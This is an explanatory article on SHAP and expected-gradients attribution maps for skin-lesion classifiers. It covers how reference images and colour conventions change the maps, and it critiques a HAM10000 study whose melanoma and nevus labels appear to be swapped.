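With a black reference, the lesion pixel gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which counts against melanoma because a black pixel would have scored higher. With a skin-coloured reference, it gets 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Both values obey the sum rule because each equals the lesion pixel's score (0.8) minus the reference pixel's score (1 for black, 0.2 for skin).

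A completely black lesion pixel has the highest score this classifier can give, but with a black reference its attribution is exactly zero because it doesn't differ from the reference. Other references likewise give zero attribution to pixels that match their brightness. The 2020 article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar is 0, which is fatal, but the reference value is also 0, so blood sugar gets no credit for the model's warning.

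### The usual references

A slightly larger toy example shows how each common background changes the map for a dark lesion on light skin. The photograph has 100 pixels, of which 30 are lesion (brightness 0.2) and 70 are skin (brightness 0.8). The score is the average of $1 - x$ over all pixels, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness, which gives 0.38. The classifier is deliberately useless because it gives every pixel the same weight, whether it shows lesion or skin. The table lists the attributions for each region.

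| Reference | Score of the reference | Lesion | Surrounding skin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.000 | −0.060 | −0.560 | −0.620 |
| Uniform average colour (0.62) | 0.380 | +0.126 | −0.126 | 0 |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | 0.380 | +0.045 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Random training images | 0.290 | +0.090 | 0 | +0.090 |
| Healthy skin | 0.200 | +0.180 | 0 | +0.180 |

A black reference puts nine tenths of the credit on the skin, because light skin differs from black four times as much as the lesion does. Sarpong and Commey call an all-zero reference "almost always wrong for image inputs", and it is especially unsuitable for a dark lesion.

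An image of zeros is not always black, however. Most programs normalise a photograph before the network sees it, subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the standard deviation. With the usual averages for everyday photographs (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue), an image of zeros is medium grey, and black is about −2.1 in the red channel. If the averages come from skin photographs, zero is roughly a skin tone. In the toy example, the lesion then gets positive credit and the skin negative credit, and any part of the lesion that has the average colour gets none. If a paper reports "a zero baseline" without describing the normalisation, readers cannot tell which of these maps they have.

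A blurred copy matches the photograph wherever the photograph is smooth. The toy row assumes that blurring changes only 15 lesion pixels and 15 skin pixels along the border, turning them all to 0.5, so that strip gets all the credit and the interior of the lesion gets none. On a real lesion, a blurred reference shifts credit toward fine structure such as streaks and the pigment network. A blue-white veil has no structure, so it would get little credit except at its rim, even if the network relied on it heavily.

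In the row for random training images, the usual choice for expected gradients, half of the training lesions are assumed to cover any given central pixel, so the average reference brightness is 0.5 there and 0.8 near the corners. The lesion gets half the credit it would get against bare skin, and skin gets none because all the toy photographs have the same skin. Real photographs differ in skin tone, hair and lighting, and all of these differences can receive credit. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background in everyday photographs.

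### Why healthy skin puts the credit on the lesion

In the last row of the table, the lesion gets all the credit even though the classifier treats lesion and skin alike. The lesion photograph differs from the photograph of bare skin only at the lesion, so values can be non-zero only there. Real skin is less uniform than the skin in the toy example. But if the skin around the lesion differs from the reference by 0.02 and the lesion differs by 0.6, the lesion still gets 30 times as much credit per pixel for the same average gradient. Credit falling on the lesion is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic, and we would expect it even from a poor classifier.

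The choice of background images can hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a network classifies dark lesions as melanoma only if the photograph has the colour cast of a certain camera. A network could learn this shortcut from a collection like HAM10000, where the camera is a clue to the diagnosis. Let the score be $c \times d$, where $c$ is 1 if the cast is present and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is darkness, here 0.6 for the lesion and 0 for healthy skin. If the healthy-skin references come from the same camera, $c$ is 1 in both images, so the cast gets no credit and the lesion gets the whole 0.6. If they come from another camera, where $c$ is 0, the lesion and the cast get 0.3 each.

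A light-skinned reference can also shift credit away from the lesion when the patient has darker skin. If the patient's skin has a brightness of 0.4 and the lesion 0.15, the skin around the lesion gets 59% of the credit for the toy classifier's prediction. The same classifier would then seem to rely on the lesion in one patient and on the surrounding skin in another.

In *DFU-GCNet*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic foot ulcers and explained it with SHAP's gradient explainer, which they say usually takes healthy skin as its reference. They conclude from these maps and those of two other methods that the network focuses strictly on lesion boundaries and ignores background artefacts. But with healthy skin as the reference, the SHAP maps would favour the ulcer to some degree even if the network did not focus strictly on the lesion.

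### The class mix and size of the background set

Expected gradients is an average over references, so a map against a mixed background set is the weighted average of the maps against each diagnosis separately:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathrm{EG}_i^{(c)}(x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of diagnosis $c$ in the background set. Suppose a slightly ragged border gets a credit of +0.30 against moles and −0.10 against melanomas, because it is more ragged than most moles but less ragged than most melanomas. If the set has six moles for every melanoma, as in HAM10000, the border gets +0.24. With equal numbers of both it gets +0.10, and with melanomas alone its credit becomes negative.

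*Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* balances its 50 background images over all seven diagnoses to keep moles from dominating. Balancing cuts the share of moles from 67% to 14% but raises the share of melanomas only from 11% to 14%. The remaining images show keratoses, carcinomas and rarer lesions. This comparison is legitimate but not neutral, since no clinic sees the seven diagnoses equally often.

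The number of images matters because a small set may be unrepresentative. If the melanoma probabilities of the background images have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 50 randomly chosen images has a standard error of about 0.04. Any error in that average shifts the total that the map must add up to by the same amount. Taking more draws from the same 50 images does not remove this error, because it only brings the map closer to the exact map for those images. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger sets gave more stable SHAP values for deep learning models, but it did not determine the best size.

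### Experiments with different references

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* is the best-known comparison of references, though it names no best one. Its 2020 experiments on everyday photographs included a blurred copy, random noise, training images and a "maximum distance" image, which sets every pixel as far as possible from its value in the photograph. The first test ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by attribution, replaced the top-ranked ones with either an average colour or blurred pixels, and measured how fast the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that such a test favours references that represent missing pixels the same way it does. In a second test, which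 removed a box around the centre of the map, all references did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the objects were mostly in the middle of the picture, as skin lesions are.

It also warns against choosing a reference because it gives the most pleasing map. In one altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, and a network learned to rely on it. Expected gradients with training images as references highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector gave a nicer outline of the digit but missed the corner. The corner was black for the digit 0, so a black reference would have given it no credit in those images.

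Later work confirms that the choice matters, at least for integrated gradients with a single reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored maps of 500 everyday photographs with a test that adds and removes the top-ranked pixels. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the reference nearly doubled the score.

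The most thorough medical test comes from Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They used pressure recordings of the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, all with the diseased area outlined. Besides the usual references, they used a healthy version of each patient's own image, made by a generative model. They measured the share of total attribution that fell outside the outline, where lower is better.

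| Reference | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated healthy version of the same image | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Expected gradients (the rows with 50 training images) did no better than a black reference on the X-rays and clearly worse on the brain scans. Black probably did well on the brain scans because tumours often look bright on MRI and the area around the head is black. Dermoscopy images show a dark lesion on lighter skin, so that advantage should not carry over. Healthy images of other people barely helped, presumably because one person's anatomy does not line up with another's. Bare skin has no anatomy to line up, so a healthy-skin background may behave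 more like the generated images in the last row.

Geiger and colleagues take the last row as evidence for their method, but part of its advantage follows from how the method works. They prove that if the healthy version differs from the original only in the diseased pixels, integrated gradients gives every other pixel exactly zero. A measure that penalises credit outside the outline rewards those zeros whether or not the network uses anything there. A ruler present in both images would get no credit, even if the network depended on it.

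In one check, they used the plain difference between the original and generated images as a map, without the network's gradients. It placed 87 to 97% of its weight outside the outline, so the gradients did contribute something, although small generator errors all over the image also spoil the plain difference. In another check, they erased everything outside the outline from a black-reference map and removed pixels from the image in order of their remaining credit. The classifier's confidence did not fall as quickly as they expected on any of the three datasets. They could not tell whether the altered images confused the classifier or whether it used information outside the outline. If it used that information, some of the credit they count as false was correct.

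### The blended images between reference and photograph

When the background image is a mole, the explainer takes gradients at blends of the melanoma and the mole. The halfway blend shows two half-transparent lesions on top of each other, with the hairs from both photographs and perhaps a faint ruler. Training shapes the network's outputs on real photographs, so its gradients on these blends are largely unconstrained.

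Odd gradients in the middle of the path can move credit from one pixel to another without breaking the sum rule, because the total depends only on the two ends of the path. The path determines how that total is split. In the camera example, with a reference from another camera, adding the colour cast first and darkening the lesion afterwards gives the lesion all 0.6. Reversing the order gives the cast all 0.6, and the straight blend gives 0.3 to each.

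A healthy-skin background produces more plausible blends, since a lesion at half contrast resembles a faint lesion, but it also favours the lesion. The training method matters too. The classifier in the HAM10000 study with 50 balanced references was trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, so its gradients on blends have some basis in training.

Other methods change the path itself. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first instead of all pixels equally, and its example maps have less noise outside the object. In the 2026 comparison above, a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail reduced the gap between the best and worst reference from 0.147 to 0.032. These tests used everyday photographs, and the SHAP explainer offers only a straight path.

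### The case for averaging, and for choosing the contrast

Expected gradients averages over many background images, so the user doesn't have to pick a single arbitrary one. Erion and colleagues presented this as an advantage over integrated gradients, and *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* gives the same reason for using the method. A dark pixel rarely matches all of 200 real photographs, so it seldom loses all its credit. But if the score is linear, a pixel equal to the background average still gets zero credit, because the positive and negative differences cancel. The user also still has to choose the collection of background images, and that choice can matter a lot even for a simple linear model. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that such a model's Shapley values changed drastically when 100 random points replaced an all-zero reference. The zero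 reference gave the more intuitive answer, but seeing that required knowledge of the model's inner workings.

Since some choice of background is unavoidable, a better defence is to choose it deliberately. A doctor examining a lesion already knows that it is not bare skin, and wants to know why the classifier suspects melanoma rather than a mole. A background set of moles (nevi) fits that question, ideally with the difference between the melanoma and nevus logits as the explained score. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies this logic to microscope slides of tumours, using references from tumour-free slides. It argues that an average image leans towards the most common class, and that random references blur the contrast when they share the class of the explained image. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* similarly explains brain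 scans against the average scan of healthy controls.

In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) instead propose a reference on which the classifier is undecided. For melanoma against nevus, that would be an image the classifier considers equally likely to be either, and the map would show which regions move the prediction toward one or the other. They tested the idea only on synthetic data.

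### What a study must report

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) asks authors who use integrated gradients to state their reference, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist adds the distribution the references come from, the number of samples and the random seeds. For a melanoma map, this means reporting how many background images were used, which collection and cameras they came from, and how many show each diagnosis. The seed in SHAP controls which images the explainer draws from the background set, but not which images the user put in the set, so a reproducible study also needs a list of the files.

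Authors should also report the average score of the background set, because the map adds up to the difference between the image's score and that average. They should state the range of skin tones in the set and, if the reference is "zero", the normalisation. Those who use HAM10000 should also confirm that the set excludes other pictures of the lesion they are explaining, because these are nearly identical to the photograph and pull the credit towards zero where the lesion is.

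## How should the colours in SHAP image plots and summary plots be read?

In a SHAP image plot, red pixels raised the score of the explained class and blue pixels lowered it, relative to the average score of the background set. A summary plot uses the same two colours for the value of a feature, such as a patient's age, and shows the direction of the effect by position. Some papers use their own colour schemes, so red can have opposite meanings in two figures.

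### How the library draws an image plot

The gradient explainer gives each pixel three numbers, one per colour channel, but a plot can give a pixel only one colour. An older copy of the library's plotting code, on the website of the software security company Snyk, adds the three numbers together, so +0.004 for red, −0.001 for green and −0.002 for blue become +0.001. The code paints positive sums red and negative sums blue, and makes sums closer to zero more transparent.

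SHAP's image plot draws a grey copy of the photograph at 15% opacity behind the attribution colours. Because the copy is grey, any blue in the panel is attribution and cannot be a blue-white veil. If the attribution colours are laid over the original colour photograph instead, readers could confuse the two. The background picture has no effect on the attributions. In the handwritten-digit example in SHAP's introduction, the user passes the negative of each picture to the plot.

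All panels in one figure share a symmetric colour scale from $-m$ to $+m$. The code sets $m$ at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute channel sums, pooled over every image and every class in the figure. One 224 × 224 photograph and seven diagnoses give 351,232 sums, and the roughly 351 that lie beyond the ends of the scale all get the deepest red or blue. If $m$ is 0.005, a pixel with a sum of 0.05 looks the same as one with a sum of 0.005. Without this clipping, a single extreme pixel would make all the others nearly invisible.

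The colour scale changes from one figure to the next. In *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, a 2021 tutorial that applies DeepExplainer to handwritten digits, separate plots of two pictures of the digit 2 have scales that differ by a factor of about ten. A GitHub user proposed a change, *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*, that would let people set the limits themselves. The user was explaining the same image at several stages of a network's training and could not compare the plots because the colour coding kept changing. SHAP's documented parameters for the image plot include the width, labels and colour map, but no limit for the scale.

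One remedy is to draw all the lesions in a single call, which puts them on a common scale. But if one lesion has attributions ten times larger than the rest, the other lesions may look blank. An author can also plot the values with other software, using fixed limits printed beside the colour bar.

The user also supplies the class names that appear above the panels, and the plotting function cannot check them against the network's outputs. If the names for melanoma and nevus are swapped, the map of the nevus score appears under the heading "melanoma" and looks normal.

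The colours also don't show which explainer produced the values. SHAP's *image plot*, the official guide to this plot, gives an example that uses PartitionExplainer with 500 runs of the network and fills in hidden rectangles from their surroundings. Red in that example means that a rectangle raised the score compared with the same picture with that area filled in, whereas in a gradient-explainer plot the comparison is with a set of other photographs. A figure caption therefore has to name the explainer as well as the class and the background set.

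### Red does not mean malignant, and blue does not mean benign

Red marks a pixel that pushed the score up relative to the reference image. It is often misread as meaning that brightening the pixel would raise the score. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, explains that a plain gradient can be read that way, while methods that use a reference image divide up the difference between two predictions. The two can have opposite signs. For example, the one-pixel classifier that gives dark pixels high scores credits a lesion pixel with +0.6 against light skin, so the plot shows it in red. Its gradient is −1, so brightening the pixel would lower the score.

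A region can also be coloured because a feature is missing from it. In the digit example from the SHAP introduction, which the digit tutorial quotes, the blank middle matters for a zero, and the gap at the top of a four distinguishes it from a nine. Those maps came from DeepExplainer, but the gradient explainer also compares the image with a background set, so it can colour missing features too. For example, a patch of lesion without a pigment network can turn red or blue if most background lesions have a network at that spot.

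Blue means only that a pixel lowered the one score being explained. In a classifier with seven diagnoses, a pixel that makes basal cell carcinoma more likely can be blue on the map of the melanoma probability, although basal cell carcinoma is also a cancer. A confirmed melanoma can contain blue patches because parts of it can look like an ordinary mole. The same patch can also change colour with the background set, as the slightly ragged border did when melanomas replaced moles as references.

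When a classifier has only two diagnoses, melanoma and nevus, the two probability maps are exact negatives of each other, because a pixel's attributions for the probabilities of all diagnoses add up to zero. If both maps use the same random draws, every red pixel in one is an equally deep blue in the other, so showing the second map adds no evidence. For example, if the melanoma probability is 0.62 and the background average is 0.20, the melanoma map adds up to +0.42 and the nevus map to −0.42.

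Logit maps do not mirror each other in this way, since a pixel can raise both logits. Even the outputs of a two-class network do not always add up to 1. Pérez and Ventura (2021), in *Melanoma Recognition by Fusing Convolutional Blocks and Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, trained a network that ends in two capsules, which are groups of units whose combined length represents the probability of nevus or melanoma. The training rule penalizes each capsule separately and does not force the two lengths to add up to 1, so a pixel could be red on both maps.

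When a figure has one panel per diagnosis, the most vivid panel may not be the predicted one. In one example from the digit tutorial, the network correctly classified a 2, but the map for 7, its second choice, had the strongest colours. The tutorial also plotted all test digits on a common scale for two networks. The maps were dotted with red for the network with 97% accuracy and mostly grey for the one with 87%. Although the tutorial raises the possibility, such plots cannot reliably reveal a network's accuracy without labels, because a network that is confidently wrong also produces scores far from the average, and its maps can be just as vivid.

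### Pale does not mean unseen

A pixel can be nearly transparent even though the network responds strongly to it. If a network raises the melanoma score for bluish pixels, whatever their brightness, a pixel might get +0.003 in the blue channel and −0.003 in the red channel. These values sum to zero, so the pixel is left unpainted. Plotting the three channels separately would show the effect.

A pixel's SHAP value can also be near zero because the credit it gets in comparison with moles cancels the credit it gets in comparison with melanomas, or because the pixel matches the reference images.

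Display choices also hide pixels. *Machine learning interpretability with feature attribution* notes that overlaying the raw values on an image may leave out pixels that contributed to the prediction. On a colour scale that runs to 0.005, a value of 0.0001 is invisible, but 20,000 such pixels add up to 2.0, a large change in a logit.

### Adding up the colours by region

Region attributions make these effects visible. Take a hypothetical network with a single output, the melanoma logit $z$, which it converts into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its average logit on the background set is −2.0. For one photograph, the lesion's core gets +1.6, its border +0.7, the surrounding skin −0.4 and a ruler at the edge of the frame +0.6. The sum rule then gives the logit of the photograph:

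$$-2.0 + 1.6 + 0.7 - 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.5$$

This corresponds to a melanoma probability of 0.62. The table adds an invented size for each region and splits each total into its red and blue parts.

| Region | Pixels | Sum of red pixels | Sum of blue pixels | Region attribution | Attribution per 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion core | 8,000 | +2.3 | −0.7 | +1.6 | +0.200 |
| Lesion border | 4,000 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.175 |
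| Surrounding skin | 37,176 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.011 |
| Ruler | 1,000 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.600 |
| Whole image | 50,176 | +5.6 | −3.1 | +2.5 | +0.050 |

The depth of a region's colour shows how concentrated its credit is, so it can't be used to judge the region's total attribution. The ruler has the deepest colour on average, three times as deep as the core's, but its total is less than half of the core's. The skin looks almost white, yet its total of −0.4 offsets more than half of the credit that the border gets.

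The border appears as a mixture of red and blue. Its total of +0.7 is the sum of 1.5 of positive credit and −0.8 of negative credit. A border with +0.7 of red and no blue would have the same total, although its map would look much less mixed. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the total, and they have to guess the total by eye if it prints only the map.

Some of the mixture may be sampling error. If the errors at different pixels were independent, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total over the 37,176 skin pixels would have an error of about $190\sigma$, while the absolute values of the errors would add up to about $30{,}000\sigma$. The errors are not independent, because one random draw determines the gradients at all pixels, but signed totals are still usually much less sensitive to speckle than totals of absolute values.

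The choice also changes the percentages that papers often report. The ruler's +0.6 is 24% of the net change of 2.5. Adding up the absolute values of all pixels instead gives 8.7, of which the ruler has 0.8, or 9%. By that measure the surrounding skin gets 30%, more than the lesion's border. Percentages of the net change can become very large when red and blue nearly cancel over the whole image. If the net change were 0.1, the same ruler would account for 600% of it.

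A region's attribution in logits also does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding the ruler's 0.6 directly to the average logit of −2.0 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.20, while adding it after the other regions raises the probability from 0.48 to 0.62. In both cases, it multiplies the odds of melanoma by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Erasing the ruler would not necessarily lower the logit by 0.6.

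Contributions in percentage points require a separate map for the probability. That map starts from the average probability of the background images, which can differ from the probability at the average logit. If half of the background images had a logit of −5 and the other half a logit of +1, the average logit would be −2.0, as before, but the average probability would be 0.37 rather than 0.12. The contributions in that map would then add up to 0.25.

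### Papers with other colour codes

Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compare seven methods on one melanoma classifier, drawing positive SHAP pixels in green and negative ones in red. A reader used to the SHAP library's colours would mistake the red pixels for evidence for the explained class, when they are evidence against it. The same figure marks relevant areas in yellow for other methods, including Grad-CAM, which has no negative values. The caption explains these colours, but people can easily leave it out when they copy the figure into a slide or review.

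Alfarhood, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning and explainable AI for effective liver tumor classification*, describe a mask over CT scans that runs from blue to pink. They read pink as a dramatic impact on the prediction and blue as no significant impact. If the mask uses SHAP's usual colours, blue marks the pixels that lowered the score most, and pixels with little impact are transparent. Their reading would be correct only if they had plotted an unsigned quantity, such as the absolute value.

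The difference matters because their task is to tell normal, benign and malignant scans apart. A deep blue patch on the map for "benign" may be the best evidence in the scan for a malignant tumour, but a radiologist who follows the published explanation would ignore it.

Blue can also have two meanings within a single paper. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion*, published by Nemili Sravani and Srinivas Koppu in August 2026, shows three kinds of maps for lesions from HAM10000. Two of them, an attention map and a map from Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), use a rainbow scale on which red is high and blue is low. Attention weights are shares that add up to 1, so blue on the attention map means a share close to zero. On the SHAP maps, blue means a negative attribution, according to the paper's text.

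| Map | Red or pink | Blue | Other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP image plot | Raised the score | Lowered the score | Transparent: close to zero |
| SHAP maps of Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues | Lowered the score | – | Green: raised the score |
| SHAP maps as Alfarhood and colleagues read them | Strong impact | Little impact | – |
| Attention and Grad-CAM++ maps of Sravani and Koppu | High value | Low value | Yellow: fairly high |
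| SHAP maps of Sravani and Koppu | Raised the score | Lowered the score | White: close to zero |

### Summary plots

A summary plot shows many predictions at once. The example in SHAP's *beeswarm plot* uses a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each row is a feature and each dot is a person. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so a dot on the right raised the prediction and a dot on the left lowered it. Its colour shows the feature's value, with red for high and blue for low. In the age row, blue dots on the left are young people whose age lowered the prediction of a high income, and a blue dot on the right would be a young person whose age raised it.

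In a summary plot for lesions, each dot is an image. If a row stands for the lesion's diameter, a blue dot on the right is a lesion whose small size raised the melanoma score. A reader who applies the rule for image plots, where blue marks regions that lowered the score, would conclude that the feature lowered it.

#### Why pixels make poor rows

The summary plot takes a table with one line per image and one column per feature. It draws one row per feature, and the SHAP documentation gives ten rows as the default. The gradient explainer's output can be forced into this form by treating each of the 150,528 input numbers as a feature, but a row would then stand for a position and channel, such as "line 90, column 130, green channel". That position may show pigment network in one photograph, bare skin in the next and a hair in a third. The dots in the row would share only a location in the frame,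 and their colours would show only whether that point was bright or dark.

Skin photographs have no standard alignment, because lesions differ in size and shape and doctors can hold the camera at any angle. Most lesions in HAM10000 are near the middle of the image, so the top ten pixels in a summary plot would probably come from there. That ranking would reflect how doctors take photographs more than how the classifier works.

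Dividing images into regions solves part of the problem. If someone outlines the core, border, surrounding skin and any ruler in every photograph, each row has the same meaning for every image, and each dot is one region's attribution. For finer regions, the ISIC 2018 data that Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues used to judge their maps include expert outlines of five dermoscopic structures, such as pigment network and streaks.

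A region has no single value that could colour its dots, so the author has to choose one, such as its average brightness or its area. Large regions tend to get more credit because they have more pixels. A photograph without a ruler gets a zero in the ruler row only because it has no ruler pixels to add up. If many background photographs contain rulers, the absence of one may have received credit, but that credit is on the skin where the rulers would have been.

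Another solution is to use features that have names from the start. *Pixel classification explained with SHAP*, a tutorial, explains a model that classifies individual pixels by their original value, their value after blurring, and the strength of edges in the blurred image. Each of these features means the same thing at every pixel in every image. A researcher could similarly train a model on measurements of each lesion's asymmetry, diameter and number of colours. A summary plot of that model would be easy to read, but it would explain the new model and not the image classifier.

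All dots in a row must also show contributions to the score for the same diagnosis. If a program explains whichever diagnosis scored highest in each image, a dot on the right shows a contribution that raised the melanoma score for one lesion and the nevus score for another.

#### What the bars leave out

Summary plots often use a bar chart instead of dots. Each bar is the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over all images, so it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output. The made-up region attributions below illustrate this for five photographs, the last of which has no ruler.

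| Region | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion border | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ruler | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.48 |

The border and the ruler have equally long bars, but the border raised the melanoma score in every image, while the ruler raised it in two images and lowered it in two others. In a summary plot drawn with dots, the border's dots would cluster to the right of zero and the ruler's would spread to both sides. According to older SHAP documentation, the summary function draws dots by default for a model with one output and bars for a model with several. Anyone who used that version on a seven-diagnosis classifier without changing the setting got the bar chart, which doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

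By default, the library sorts the rows of a summary plot by mean absolute SHAP value, which favours features with a moderate effect in many images. A ruler that appears in one photograph out of twenty and adds 3.0 to the logit there has a mean of 0.15, so it ranks below a feature that adds 0.2 every time. The beeswarm guide shows how to sort by the largest absolute value instead, which puts the ruler first and is more useful for finding rare faults.

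### A HAM10000 study in which the method and the maps disagree

Sravani and Koppu applied the gradient explainer to a classifier relevant to dermatologists, and their paper shows how much can go wrong between computing SHAP values and captioning the plots. Their classifier combines three vision transformers, which split a photograph into patches and relate the patches to one another. A small fourth network takes the probabilities from all three and produces the final scores. The combination classified 98.37% of 1,103 validation photographs correctly, but they had also used validation accuracy to choose which version of the transformers to keep. Accuracy averaged 96.14% in three-fold cross-validation.

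They state that they used SHAP's GradientExplainer, but the formula they print is a different one:

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j - x'_j)\right]$$

It takes the gradient only at the photograph $x$, and not at blends of the photograph and the background images.

In the two-pixel example, where the score is $x_1x_2$ and the image is (0.8, 0.6), the gradient at the image is (0.6, 0.8). The image differs from the average reference by (0.6, 0.5). The printed formula therefore gives 0.36 and 0.40, while the expected gradients are 0.20 and 0.24. The formula's values add up to 0.76, but the score exceeds the background average by only 0.44, so the formula breaks the sum rule. It also brings back the saturation problem.

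If Sravani and Koppu called the library as they state, the maps show expected gradients and only the printed formula is wrong, but if they programmed that formula themselves, the maps show something else. Comparing the total of one map with the difference between the image's score and the average background score would help tell these cases apart, but the paper gives neither number.

#### Blue from positive numbers

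The next step is to reduce the three channels to one value per pixel. The SHAP plotting code adds them up with their signs. Sravani and Koppu's formula averages their absolute values:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |\phi_c|$$

This cannot be negative. They then smooth the map with an 11 × 11 pixel Gaussian filter, divide it by its own 99th percentile, clip it at −1 and 1, and draw it on a scale from blue through white to red. None of these steps can turn a positive number into a negative one, so the map should run only from white to red. Yet they describe blue areas on the skin around melanomas and nevi and interpret them as evidence against the predicted class.

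The program may have averaged the signed values, in which case the formula is a mistake and the blue areas really are negative. Or the plotting software may have stretched the colour scale to fit the data, so that the lowest values, close to zero, became blue. Blue would then mark the pixels with the least influence, and the description of them as suppressive would be wrong. The paper's text fits both explanations.

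Dividing each map by its own 99th percentile also means that about 500 of its 50,176 pixels reach the end of the colour scale, whether their attributions are large or tiny. A vivid map is therefore not a sign of strong evidence, and comparing the depth of colour between two lesions makes little sense. The smoothing spreads the credit given to a thin line, such as a hair or a ruler mark, over the skin next to it.

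The paper is also inconsistent about which class the colours refer to. The methods section states that the maps explain the predicted class, but the results section describes red pixels as pushing towards the correct class. The two classes are the same for most images. For the 18 photographs that the classifier got wrong, red pixels supported the wrong diagnosis.

#### 883 melanomas

The most serious problem concerns the names of the diagnoses. The paper reports the following numbers of photographs.

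| Diagnosis as named in the paper | Images in HAM10000 | Validation images | Share in validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus (NV) | 6,705 | 46 | 0.7% |
| Melanoma (MEL) | 1,113 | 883 | 79% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 88 | 8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 35 | 7% |
| Actinic keratosis | 327 | 30 | 9% |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 13 | 9% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 8 | 7% |

Sravani and Koppu built the validation set from 20% of the lesions that had only one photograph, keeping the proportions of the diagnoses roughly equal in both parts of the split. Their paper gives 883 as the number of melanomas in the validation set in some passages and as the number of nevi in another. If 883 were a fifth of the single-photograph melanomas, there would be about 4,400 of them, four times the number of melanoma images in the whole collection. The numbers make sense if the two labels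 are swapped, which gives 883 nevi and 46 melanomas, or 13% and 4% of their classes.

The swap is an inference from these counts, but alphabetical ordering could explain it. The abbreviation MEL comes before NV, while the full name "melanocytic nevi" comes before "melanoma". The other five diagnoses keep the same positions in both orderings. A program that numbered the diagnoses by full name but labelled the results by abbreviation would therefore swap only these two.

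The training weights fit the same explanation. Sravani and Koppu multiplied the penalty for errors on nevi, the most common class, by 3.8, saying this would stop the network from classifying melanomas as nevi. A higher penalty for missing nevi should make that mistake more likely. It would have the intended effect if the class that the program called NV was actually melanoma. But the mistake could be in the program, the tables or the text written from them, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

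If the names are swapped, the main clinical result changes. The paper reports that the combined classifier misclassified 9 of 883 melanomas, 78% fewer than the 42 misclassified by the weakest of its three transformers. Those 883 lesions would be nevi. The combined classifier would have recognized 44 of the 46 real melanomas, one fewer than the best of the three transformers, which would have recognized 43, 44 and 45 on their own.

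In the map labelled melanoma, Sravani and Koppu see red on the dark, irregular core and blue on the lighter skin around it, and they conclude that this matches the asymmetric border and colour variation by which doctors recognize melanoma. In the map labelled nevus, they see red on two dark areas and blue on the lighter skin, and they find the symmetry typical of a benign lesion. Apart from the words for symmetry, the two descriptions are nearly the same. If the figure uses the same list of names as the tables, the melanoma and nevus labels are swapped, yet Sravani and Koppu still found that each map matched the criteria for its label. The file names of the pictured lesions would show whether the figure's labels are swapped, since anyone can look up the diagnoses in HAM10000.

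## Are the maps stable, and do they depend on what the model learned?

If a map can seem to fit either diagnosis, as Sravani and Koppu's may, its shape may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can test this by erasing what the network learned and recomputing the map. They can also check whether the map stays roughly the same when they repeat the calculation or retrain the network.

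### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for attribution maps, which are also called saliency maps. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output layer back towards the image, and recomputed the map along the way. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network learned. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. On new images, the network trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing.

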